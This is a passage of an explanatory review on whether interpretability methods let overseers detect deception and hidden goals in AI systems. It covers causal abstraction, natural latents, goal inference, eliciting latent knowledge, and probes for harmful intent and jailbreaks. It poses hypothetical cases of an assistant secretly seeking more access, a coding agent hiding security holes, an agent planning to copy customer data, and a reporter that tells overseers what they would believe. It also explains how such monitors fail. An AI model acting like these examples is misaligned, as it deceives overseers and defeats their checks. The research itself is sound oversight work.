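Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding in computer arithmetic, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption almost surely. The third can fail in theory, though they cite evidence that language models can produce every output in practice. Given these assumptions, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Because the activation identifies the input, the map can store the algorithm's answer for every swap and supply an activation that makes the network output that answer, so the map performs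 the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

In their experiments, trained maps came close to doing this. They trained a small network on the same task with two pairs. Linear maps matched the two-variable hypothesis well in early layers and poorly in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so that apparent finding disappeared. The most flexible maps still reached more than 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Although the theorem covers any algorithm, another hypothesis, in which the network simply copies its first shape, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

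They then tested four sizes of language model from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for the task with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

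A flexible map could lead an overseer to find an honest algorithm in a dishonest model. The two assistants, for example, behave identically in ordinary work but have different motives. Where their behaviour agrees, the hypotheses "it wants the task done" and "it wants more access" give the same outputs, so with unrestricted maps, either hypothesis could pass the test on either assistant.

#### Restricting the maps

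Linear maps avoid the extreme form of the problem. In the largest Pythia model, they became accurate about as fast as the model learned the task, whereas a large non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal reason to prefer linear maps. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they may also contribute part of the solution.

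Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which class to use. They note that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such variables in small recurrent networks. The lack of examples is weak evidence that large language models store causal variables linearly, because most of the work Geiger and colleagues review assumed linear maps.

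A stricter test of generalisation also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently memorised how to handle particular names. They had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the memorisation. An overseer testing a hypothesis about deception would need to hold out whole kinds of lie, not just individual examples.

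### Discovering causal variables without a hypothesis

All these tests start with a hypothesis that someone has written down. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the simpler model from the network's activity alone. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors. If $A_{ij}=1$ means that neuron $i$ influences neuron $j$, then

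$$A_{ij}=1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \text{for some factor } k,\; Q_{ik}=1 \text{ and } R_{jk}=1$$

where $Q$ lists which neurons feed each factor and $R$ lists which neurons each factor influences. A table $A$ that a few factors can generate in this way has low rank. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction of the neurons. Fixing a neuron's value has the same consequences whether one follows them through the neurons or through the factors.

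Many different sets of factors could generate the same table, so the researchers assume that each factor has at least one neuron that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one neuron that it alone influences. These neurons are called anchors. If neuron 7 feeds only factor 2, then it influences exactly the same neurons as factor 2. Anchors let the researchers read every factor's connections from the table without knowing in advance which neurons are anchors. The factors' numerical values remain ambiguous because, without further assumptions, any relabelling of a factor's values would fit the data equally well.

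The method maximises the probability of each neuron's value given the neurons that feed it, with a few factors in between, so it is a predictive objective with a bottleneck. The method adds the known order of the layers, the anchors, and the assumption that no unmeasured variable influences several neurons at once, and these additions allow a causal reading. In simulations, where the true factors were known, training also included data from interventions.

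The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least some of the relationships were linear. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the average correlations were between 0.58 and 0.70 when Saulus and colleagues randomly mixed the factors together in a subset of these tests. When all the relationships were non-linear, the learned factors' average correlation fell to 0.63, though a measure that allows for curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

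Their only test on trained networks used five small ones that had learned to classify numbers up to a million by whether they are divisible by 6. A person would check whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers recorded all 96 hidden neurons and fitted three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. The measure that allows for curved relationships gave scores of 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Irrelevant properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14.

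The result for even numbers is convincing, but the other two are not. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that recorded only evenness would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. A factor that recorded only the final answer would have a correlation of 0.63 with divisibility by 3, about twice the method's score. The networks may not compute divisibility by 3 as a separate step, and Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use a shortcut that works only up to a million. The recordings also left out the digits, which influence every neuron in the first layer, so the assumption about unmeasured variables did not strictly hold.

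To use the theory for oversight, a researcher would also have to know the true number of factors, which is unrealistic for a language model. The main reason for wanting a causal variable is to predict how the network's output will change when that variable is changed, but nobody has yet tested this by changing one of the discovered factors.

### Whether causes predict better in unfamiliar situations

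If causes persist when conditions change but other correlates may not, causal variables should also be better predictors under the new conditions. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, first with familiar kinds of prompt and then with altered ones.

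In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had identified and located the intermediate variables that the model computes. The team's best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value of one of these variables from a new prompt and inserts it into runs on old prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts, it has probably processed the new prompt in the usual way, and its answer is probably right.

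Each method's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. On familiar price questions, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation's fell to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten kinds of altered prompt.

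This comparison changes both the variable and the method, so it does not isolate the benefit of using a cause. Huang, Tao and colleagues also applied the same type of probe to the causal variables and to the last token. In six of the ten altered settings, the probe on the causal variables scored 0.02 to 0.22 higher. In the other four, which came from the two tasks whose mechanisms are only partly known, the two probes scored practically the same. Choosing a causal variable therefore helps prediction, but some of the advantage of counterfactual simulation comes from running the intervention.

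The experiment supports the lesson of the bar example with evidence from a real language model. Many features predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did on altered ones, and those few were largely the ones that affected the answer. Training with a predictive objective on familiar prompts alone would have done little to favor those features over the others.

### Who proposes the variable

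In each of these successes, people already knew what to look for. For decades, psychologists had studied the task with two pairs of shapes. Earlier researchers had supplied the mechanism for the price questions. Even in the divisibility experiment, where the factors came without labels, the researchers could interpret the factors only by comparing them with steps a person would take.

Someone would have to do the same for deception. The definition by Ward and others gives three candidate variables: the model's belief, the conclusion it expects the listener to draw, and its aim. In an interchange intervention, a researcher would copy the aim from one conversation into another and check whether the model starts or stops misleading the listener.

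To predict the result of the swap, the researchers must know what the model wanted in both conversations, and the field lacks labels of this kind. They could get labels by instructing a model to lie in some conversations and tell the truth in others. A variable that passed the test would then control whether the model lies when told to. But it might be a variable for following that instruction, which a model that lied for its own reasons might never use.

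## Whether accurate prediction fixes the concepts an overseer uses

In the experiments on causal variables, people had to supply a concept before they could test it. This matters more because accurate predictors can use different concepts, so a good set of predictive variables may not include the overseer's. For example, one person can describe a rectangle by its width and height, and another by its area and proportions, and both will make the same predictions about it. However, there are arguments that good predictors will usually converge on the same concepts, and for some concepts a theorem guarantees it.

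### Goals as patterns that predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than an item-by-item list. He uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Certain clusters, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can forecast much of the grid's behaviour with a tiny fraction of the work needed to update every cell. Dennett then imagines a grid so large that its cells form a chess computer. Predicting its next move cell by cell would take an enormous amount of calculation, but someone who assumes that the computer wants to win can predict the move by thinking about chess.

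For Dennett, beliefs and goals are real in the same way as gliders. He held that we can attribute them to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and he called this the intentional stance. If he is right, a predictive objective with a bottleneck looks like a good tool for finding goals, since it favors compact descriptions that predict well. But Dennett did not think prediction would always settle which beliefs or goals a system has. He accepted that two observers could attribute quite different beliefs to the same person, with no deeper fact to show which was right.

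MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the intentional stance into a number. They choose a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$, and work out how agents with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For a single decision, an agent in situation $s$ takes action $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

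At $\beta=0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Among all the ways to achieve a given average utility, this rule is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. The score is how much better the best-fitting $\beta$ predicts the system's real behaviour $\pi$ than a uniform guess among $n$ actions does:

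$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\tfrac1n\Big]$$

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best-fitting agent also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the mouse scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms they use). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, as would any system measured against a goal it cannot influence. When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour.

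But a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28 bits for the goal of getting it, because negative values of $\beta$ describe an agent that acts against its goal, and they predict this mouse well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. This fix is sensible, but it adds the assumption that agents tend to get what they want.

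### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make a more general case for convergence that applies to concepts of any kind. They point out that small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already share most of the candidate meanings with the adults who teach them. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. Wentworth and Lorell ask when such agreement is guaranteed.

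They consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who study a system with two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values, but each explains the combinations with a different hidden variable, $\Lambda_A$ or $\Lambda_B$. Each variable has to mediate between the parts, which means accounting for everything that connects them:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

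Alice wants to be sure that someone could calculate her variable from Bob's, whichever mediating variable Bob happens to use. The theorem states that she can be sure exactly when her variable is also redundant, so that either part determines it alone:

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that mediates and is redundant is a natural latent.

These conditions are enough to make Alice's variable a function of Bob's. For any fixed value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent because his variable mediates between them, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both are always equal to Alice's variable, so hers is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

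The conditions are also necessary. Bob can use $X_1$ as his hidden variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_2$ too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result holds approximately when its conditions do. If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_m$ bits and redundancy by $\varepsilon_r$ bits, Bob's variable leaves at most $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_r$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Bob's variable is the bias, and Alice's is whether the first batch had more heads than tails. The second batch also reveals Alice's variable unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her variable, so the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

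#### Temperature and a hidden plan

Temperature passes the test. In a gas at equilibrium, measurements in any two regions give almost exactly the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the motion of the molecules in one region from their motion in a distant one. If an alien physicist had never heard of temperature but had a variable that explained everything the two regions have in common, we could calculate the temperature from that variable.

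A plan inside an AI agent can easily fail the test. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the agent's activations during two stretches of work. Both reflect the topic of the work, but only $X_1$ encodes a plan to copy customer data next week. Knowing $X_2$ leaves the plan completely uncertain, so the plan is not redundant. Bob can use the topic as his only hidden variable and treat the plan as random variation within $X_1$. His model still gives every combination of activations the right probability, so it is exactly as accurate as one that includes the plan, even though nothing in his hidden variable corresponds to the plan.

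The result depends on how the observers divide the system. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large parts, because half of a long series of die rolls gives a far better estimate of the die's bias than one roll does. Similarly, if an intent left faint traces throughout an agent's work, an overseer might be able to infer it from either half of a long record, though not from a single token. Wentworth and Lorell also expect a natural latent whenever one component of a changing system persists while the rest gets scrambled, so a lasting goal is a better candidate than a passing one. A goal that stays dormant through one of the parts would be harder for an overseer to identify this way.

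#### What the guarantee leaves open

Even for temperature, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable as a whole contains the concept. It doesn't guarantee that a single feature isolates the concept or that the calculation is easy. If Bob uses the raw state of one region as his variable, the theorem implies only that we can calculate the temperature from raw data, which we knew already.

Alice and Bob have the same concept, up to relabelling, only if both of their variables are natural. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to be common among predictors with limited capacity, because a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in that every other mediator contains at least as much information. This is a plausible reason to be optimistic about bottlenecks, but the theorem does not show that training will find the smallest mediator, and the bottleneck may be too narrow to hold it.

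Training can make networks alike for reasons other than accurate prediction. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about certain deep linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. When two of these networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, apart from a rotation. This holds even if the networks differ in size and training data. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss lack this property, so the convergence comes from how training searches among equally accurate solutions. Ziyin and Chuang identify at least six ways it could fail.

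### How much noise a shared concept can survive

Exact natural latents almost never exist in noisy systems. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) illustrates this with two observers who each see one bit. If the bits are always equal, their common value is a natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces the second bit 1% of the time, the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information. But no informative variable can be read perfectly from both, because every combination of values is now possible. Any useful version of the theory therefore has to tolerate errors.

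A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how small the errors can be. Let $m$ be the mediation error, the information that the parts still share once we know the variable. Let $r_1$ be the redundancy error for the first part, which is what $X_2$ would add to our knowledge of the variable if we already knew $X_1$, and define $r_2$ the other way round. For any variable and any two parts,

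$$r_1+r_2=\big[I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)\big]+m$$

The bracket is the amount of information the variable carries beyond what the parts share. A variable that explains all the agreement usually has to carry some extra information, and this extra is what a single part cannot reveal. If the parts are single numbers that follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the best variable with $m=0$ has a redundancy error of

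$$r_1=r_2=\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$$

As the correlation approaches 1, this error rises to half a bit. It drops to zero only when the two parts become identical.

We can apply these formulas to the invented figures for topic and intent from the toy calculation on bottlenecks, this time taking the past and future of a conversation as the two parts.

| | Topic | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the parts | 0.95 | 0.3 |
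| Information the parts share | 1.68 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Redundancy error if the variable explains all of it | 0.48 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Smallest possible value of the largest error | 0.20 bits | 0.04 bits |

An error of half a bit is modest for topic, because the parts share over three times as much information. For intent, a variable that explained all the agreement would have a redundancy error nearly three times the 0.07 bits the parts share. Even the best compromise has an error of 0.04 bits on each condition, which is over half of what they share. An empty variable would leave all 0.07 bits unexplained and have no other error, so the best concept of intent is only slightly better than none. If the correlation were higher, intent would look more like topic.

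The best variables in these calculations are partly random, but a concept that an overseer could read off the data should be a definite function of the data. For years nobody could prove that such a function exists whenever a random variable is close to natural. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, proved it for any two parts with finitely many values, with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. The function's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the random variable, and further computer-checked work soon reduced this factor to 96. The factor cannot fall below about 1.95. At 96, a total error of 0.1 bits could become almost 10 bits, so the result is so far informative only when the original errors are very small.

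### The tiny-mixtures objection

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), by the theory's developers, shows that nearly equal predictions may not be enough, at least on one standard measure of closeness.

In their example, a channel carries a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, which she can read from either end. Bob's is empty because he sees nothing for it to explain. Both variables satisfy the two conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

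The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is the average number of bits of evidence needed to move from one to the other. For Alice and Bob it is about 50 bits, but their concepts differ by a million bits. Longer messages can make the mismatch arbitrarily large, so no bound on the divergence of the kind the developers hoped for can hold.

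The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Alice and Bob disagree about nearly everything that will happen, so one transmission would show which of them was right. Readers made this point in reply to the post and added that decisive evidence should sometimes overturn a whole set of concepts. Two systems that learned from similar data would probably not disagree in this way.

Neither the 2025 version of the theorem nor Lorell's 2026 proof resolves the objection. The 2025 version still assumes exactly equal predictions and allows error only in mediation and redundancy. Lorell's proof compares two kinds of variable under one set of predictions.

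This problem has partial repairs. The 2024 post describes a standard way to build a natural latent, by redrawing each part at random from its probabilities given the rest. If Alice and Bob each built a variable this way, the two variables would still differ by a million bits, but what their values imply about the channel would agree to within about 100 bits. The developers later extended this to a general bound, which they call mediocre because it weakens as the number of parts increases. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proposes a stricter test, which requires a variable to stay natural however the theories in a mixture are weighted. A variable that passes is approximately natural under each theory separately. Neither Alice's message nor Bob's empty variable would pass, so neither Alice nor Bob could mistake their own variable for a concept that the other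 must share.

The assumption of equal predictions is the more basic difficulty for oversight, because people want help overseeing systems that predict some things better than they do. The theorem can still apply to the parts of the world that people and the system predict equally well, which may include gases and diamonds but not the system's own plans.

### Why behaviour does not determine a goal

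Even perfect prediction would leave goals undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible state, and so has nothing more to learn from watching. They write this complete pattern of behaviour as a policy $\pi$. A reward function $R$ describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$ describes how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair for which

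$$p(R)=\pi$$

Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$, because the planner could ignore the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, the behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

Scientists usually choose among explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show that preferring the simplest pair does not help. Any pair can be run to produce $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Several absurd pairs are about as simple as $\pi$. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does. A realistic account of someone's desires and biases would probably need a longer program,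 so a preference for simplicity would count against that account.

The same trick can inflate a measure of goal-directedness. If the candidate goals include "do exactly what this system does", any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score.

#### The chess player who wants to lose

The true explanation also has an equally simple opposite. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner $-p$ that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing the planner and the reward together changes nothing:

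$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

The usual explanation of a strong chess player's moves is that she wants to win and picks the move that most helps her do so. Another is that she wants to lose but is perfectly anti-rational, so she always picks the worst move for that aim. Both explanations predict the same move in every position. The second needs only two extra minus signs, which add very little to a program that encodes it.

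Watching her play more games will not help, because there is no difference in behavior to find. The two assistants, by contrast, had different motives, so they could act differently in a new situation.

The proof has a technical weakness, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would have to be contrived. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so they call some of their results semi-formal.

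The choice between two accounts that predict the same behaviour matters as soon as someone changes the planner and leaves the goal alone. If a coach cured the player's supposed irrationality, she would keep winning on one account and start losing on the other. The choice also matters to anyone who acts on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the player's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

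A coding agent might leave security holes in certain kinds of program because it is trying to insert them and is good at hiding them, or because it is trying to write secure code and has a blind spot. If both explanations fit all its behaviour, predicting where the next hole will appear does not show whether the agent is sabotaging the work.

### Assumptions about rationality

One reply is that we are entitled to assume more than simplicity. People routinely infer each other's goals, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", which cannot be learned from any amount of observation. Even one such assumption, for instance that the chess player does better than chance at getting what she wants, is enough to rule out the reversed account. The sign correction that MacDermott and colleagues suggest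 has the same effect. When Ward and colleagues derive intent from behaviour, their proof also relies on such an assumption, namely that the agent adapts optimally.

It is hard to choose an assumption that is both strong enough to be useful and true. People are commonly assumed to be noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions, as in the formula for $\pi_\beta$. But human mistakes are often systematic. Under this assumption, someone who repeatedly gives in to the same temptation will seem to prefer it. Language models also make systematic mistakes, which sometimes differ from a person's, so the judgements people share about each other may not carry over to models.

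Knowing how a system was trained is of limited help in working out what goal it learned. Developers know that training rewarded the agent for writing secure code, but agents with different goals earn the same reward if they behave the same way in training. For example, one agent performed well in training even though it had learned to go to a fixed spot instead of to the coin.

### Evidence from inside the network

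The impossibility proof assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. With access to activations, a researcher can rule out some explanations that behaviour leaves open. Suppose a network seems to represent the object it is heading for, and a researcher replaces that representation with one from a run in which the network headed for a different object. If the network now heads for that different object, its planner does not ignore its goals. Similarly, a researcher could check whether the coding agent represents the security hole while writing the code. If it does, and it takes steps to conceal the hole, a blind spot is an unlikely explanation.

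An overseer still has to interpret this evidence. A chess program that picks the move with the highest score for winning and one that picks the move with the lowest score for losing may contain the same numbers with opposite signs, so calling the score a desire to win is partly a matter of convention. That ambiguity is harmless as long as everyone uses the same convention. A worse problem is that an overseer who allowed translations as flexible as the non-linear maps of Sutter and colleagues could find almost any planner and any goal in a program.

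*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally to both approaches. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that those who look inside a system also lack a principled way to decide which internal states count as goals, so they are probing for objectives that nobody has specified. The paper concludes that there is no objective measure of goal-directedness, and recommends simulations to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges when many agents interact.

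It is fair to demand a specification for every probe for intent, but an overseer need not accept so strong a conclusion. Once someone has fixed a class of goals and a model of competence, how well these predict the system's behavior is a question of fact, and so is the effect of an intervention. The choice of class remains open to argument, as Dennett would have expected, but an overseer can make it with particular decisions in mind, such as whether to give an agent an administrator's password.

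### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a network represents the facts an overseer wants to know, the overseer still has to extract them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

In the main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft, because it has to work out what happens in the vault to forecast the footage, but a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

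The developers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases: a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage.

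| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a picture of it | Apparently the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the third case, which people cannot label correctly. If the developers included it anyway, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

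Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the direct translator without such labels, and look for a conceivable situation in which each would fail. For instance, developers could penalise complicated reporters, but if the predictor represents the world in very unfamiliar terms, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person. Developers could instead penalise slow reporters, since simulating a person's reasoning takes a lot of computation, but translation could be slower still if the predictor's concepts are far enough from ours. These are worst cases, and the report does not establish how often real training would produce a human simulator.

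The natural latents theorem is of limited help here. If a second camera is added and the thief fools both, neither recording reveals whether the diamond is there, so its presence is not redundant across the two. The viewer's belief about the diamond is redundant, because either recording is enough to work out what the viewer would believe. The theorem's guarantee would then cover the viewer's mistaken belief better than the fact. Scales under the diamond would help, but only if the thief did not replace it with an object of equal weight.

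Where the theorem applies, the fact can be calculated from the predictor's variables, so a direct translator exists, but training may still produce the simulator instead. The same problem could arise in a Predictive Concept Decoder, which learns to answer questions from the subject model's consistent behaviour. When that behaviour and the model's internal state imply the same answer, training cannot distinguish a decoder that reports the state from one that guesses the behaviour. Some researchers have tried to avoid labelled answers by searching activations for any variable that is as logically consistent as truth should be, but a variable that tracks a careful human observer's beliefs would be nearly as consistent.

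## Tests of unsupervised features on deception, harmful intent and hidden goals

Researchers have tested several label-free methods on properties that overseers care about, but few of those methods use a predictive objective. Most reconstruct activations, as SAEs do, or look for a variable that obeys the logic of true and false statements.

Some of the results should still apply to prediction. Losses for reconstruction, consistency and forecasting contain no term for deception, so any of them can be low even if the learned variables don't track it. Someone also has to interpret those variables. If a probe trained on labels can read a property from the raw activations, a predictive method with the same input could in principle have kept that property.

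An SAE's error rate on lies or harmful requests is a poor guide to how well a predictive method would do, because an SAE drops properties that contribute little to the variance of an activation, while a text predictor drops those that contribute little to predicting the text.

### Searching for what a model knows

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge without labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs the model on it twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe turns the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each answer is true, and training minimises

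$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only property a probe can track to minimize this loss. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an odd number of words, a probe has zero loss if it outputs $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when the property holds and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute the property, so they also ran experiments.

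In one experiment, Chinchilla-70B was given film reviews, and the probes were meant to detect whether each review was positive. The researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more natural version, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion. (They may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.) In a third version, the researchers stated in the prompt that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then matched the answer Alice would give for companies, even though she had not stated one.

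Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency-based search finds whichever property is most prominent in the activations. Principal component analysis made similar predictions, even though it ignores consistency and finds the direction along which activations vary most.

A probe trained on correct answers still worked well, so the activations contained the information. The search returned a single direction that lacked this information, and an overseer would have mistaken that direction for the model's knowledge. The researchers noticed this only because they had planted the distractions and knew the right answers.

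A predictive objective might keep both Alice's opinion and the truth, if both affect the text. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what they write. But keeping all these beliefs would not show which, if any, was the model's own.

### Detecting harmful requests

An SAE returns many features instead of one, so it is less likely to miss a property because another is more prominent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAE features help to recognise requests with harmful intent. They expected that a probe limited to a few features would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

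The training set for the Gemma 2 9B probes had 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get round a model's refusals). The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. It also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

A dense probe, which reads the whole activation, was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes that combined five or more features nearly matched the dense probe on familiar prompts but generalised less well, although the team had expected them to generalise better.

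A dense probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations scored only slightly lower than one on the originals, so the SAE had kept most of the information. The main failure was mixing, since no small set of features reliably tracked harmful intent across new jailbreaks. The team knew it was looking for harmful intent and had labels for it.

In a reply to the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not help sparse probes generalise, so the test is weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. Another reader suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature for the model's concept would then score lower on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, but could better predict whether the model will refuse. An overseer might want either concept, depending on whether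 the aim is to enforce a human standard or to predict the model's behaviour.

SAE features were more useful for finding an unexpected flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format, which presumably also helped the dense probe. Other researchers have found similar flaws by reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, so an SAE may not be necessary for this.

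#### Conflicting results on other models

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) found larger gaps. Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Subject model | Probe on raw activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
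| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

Rahman blames the reconstruction objective, arguing that the SAE discards the directions that separate safe from unsafe prompts because they account for little of the variance in the activations. On this account the features lack the information, whereas in the Google DeepMind experiment they retained most of it. Both accounts could be right, since the two studies used different SAEs and different data. If Rahman's is right for some models, a method trained to predict text might preserve that information.

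Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, got better results from SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 features. They took each feature's highest value in a passage and trained a probe on the 1,000 features that differed most between the two classes. Given enough labels, this probe beat an ordinary probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. For harassment, as few as ten features gave competitive results, so that property was concentrated in a small number of features.

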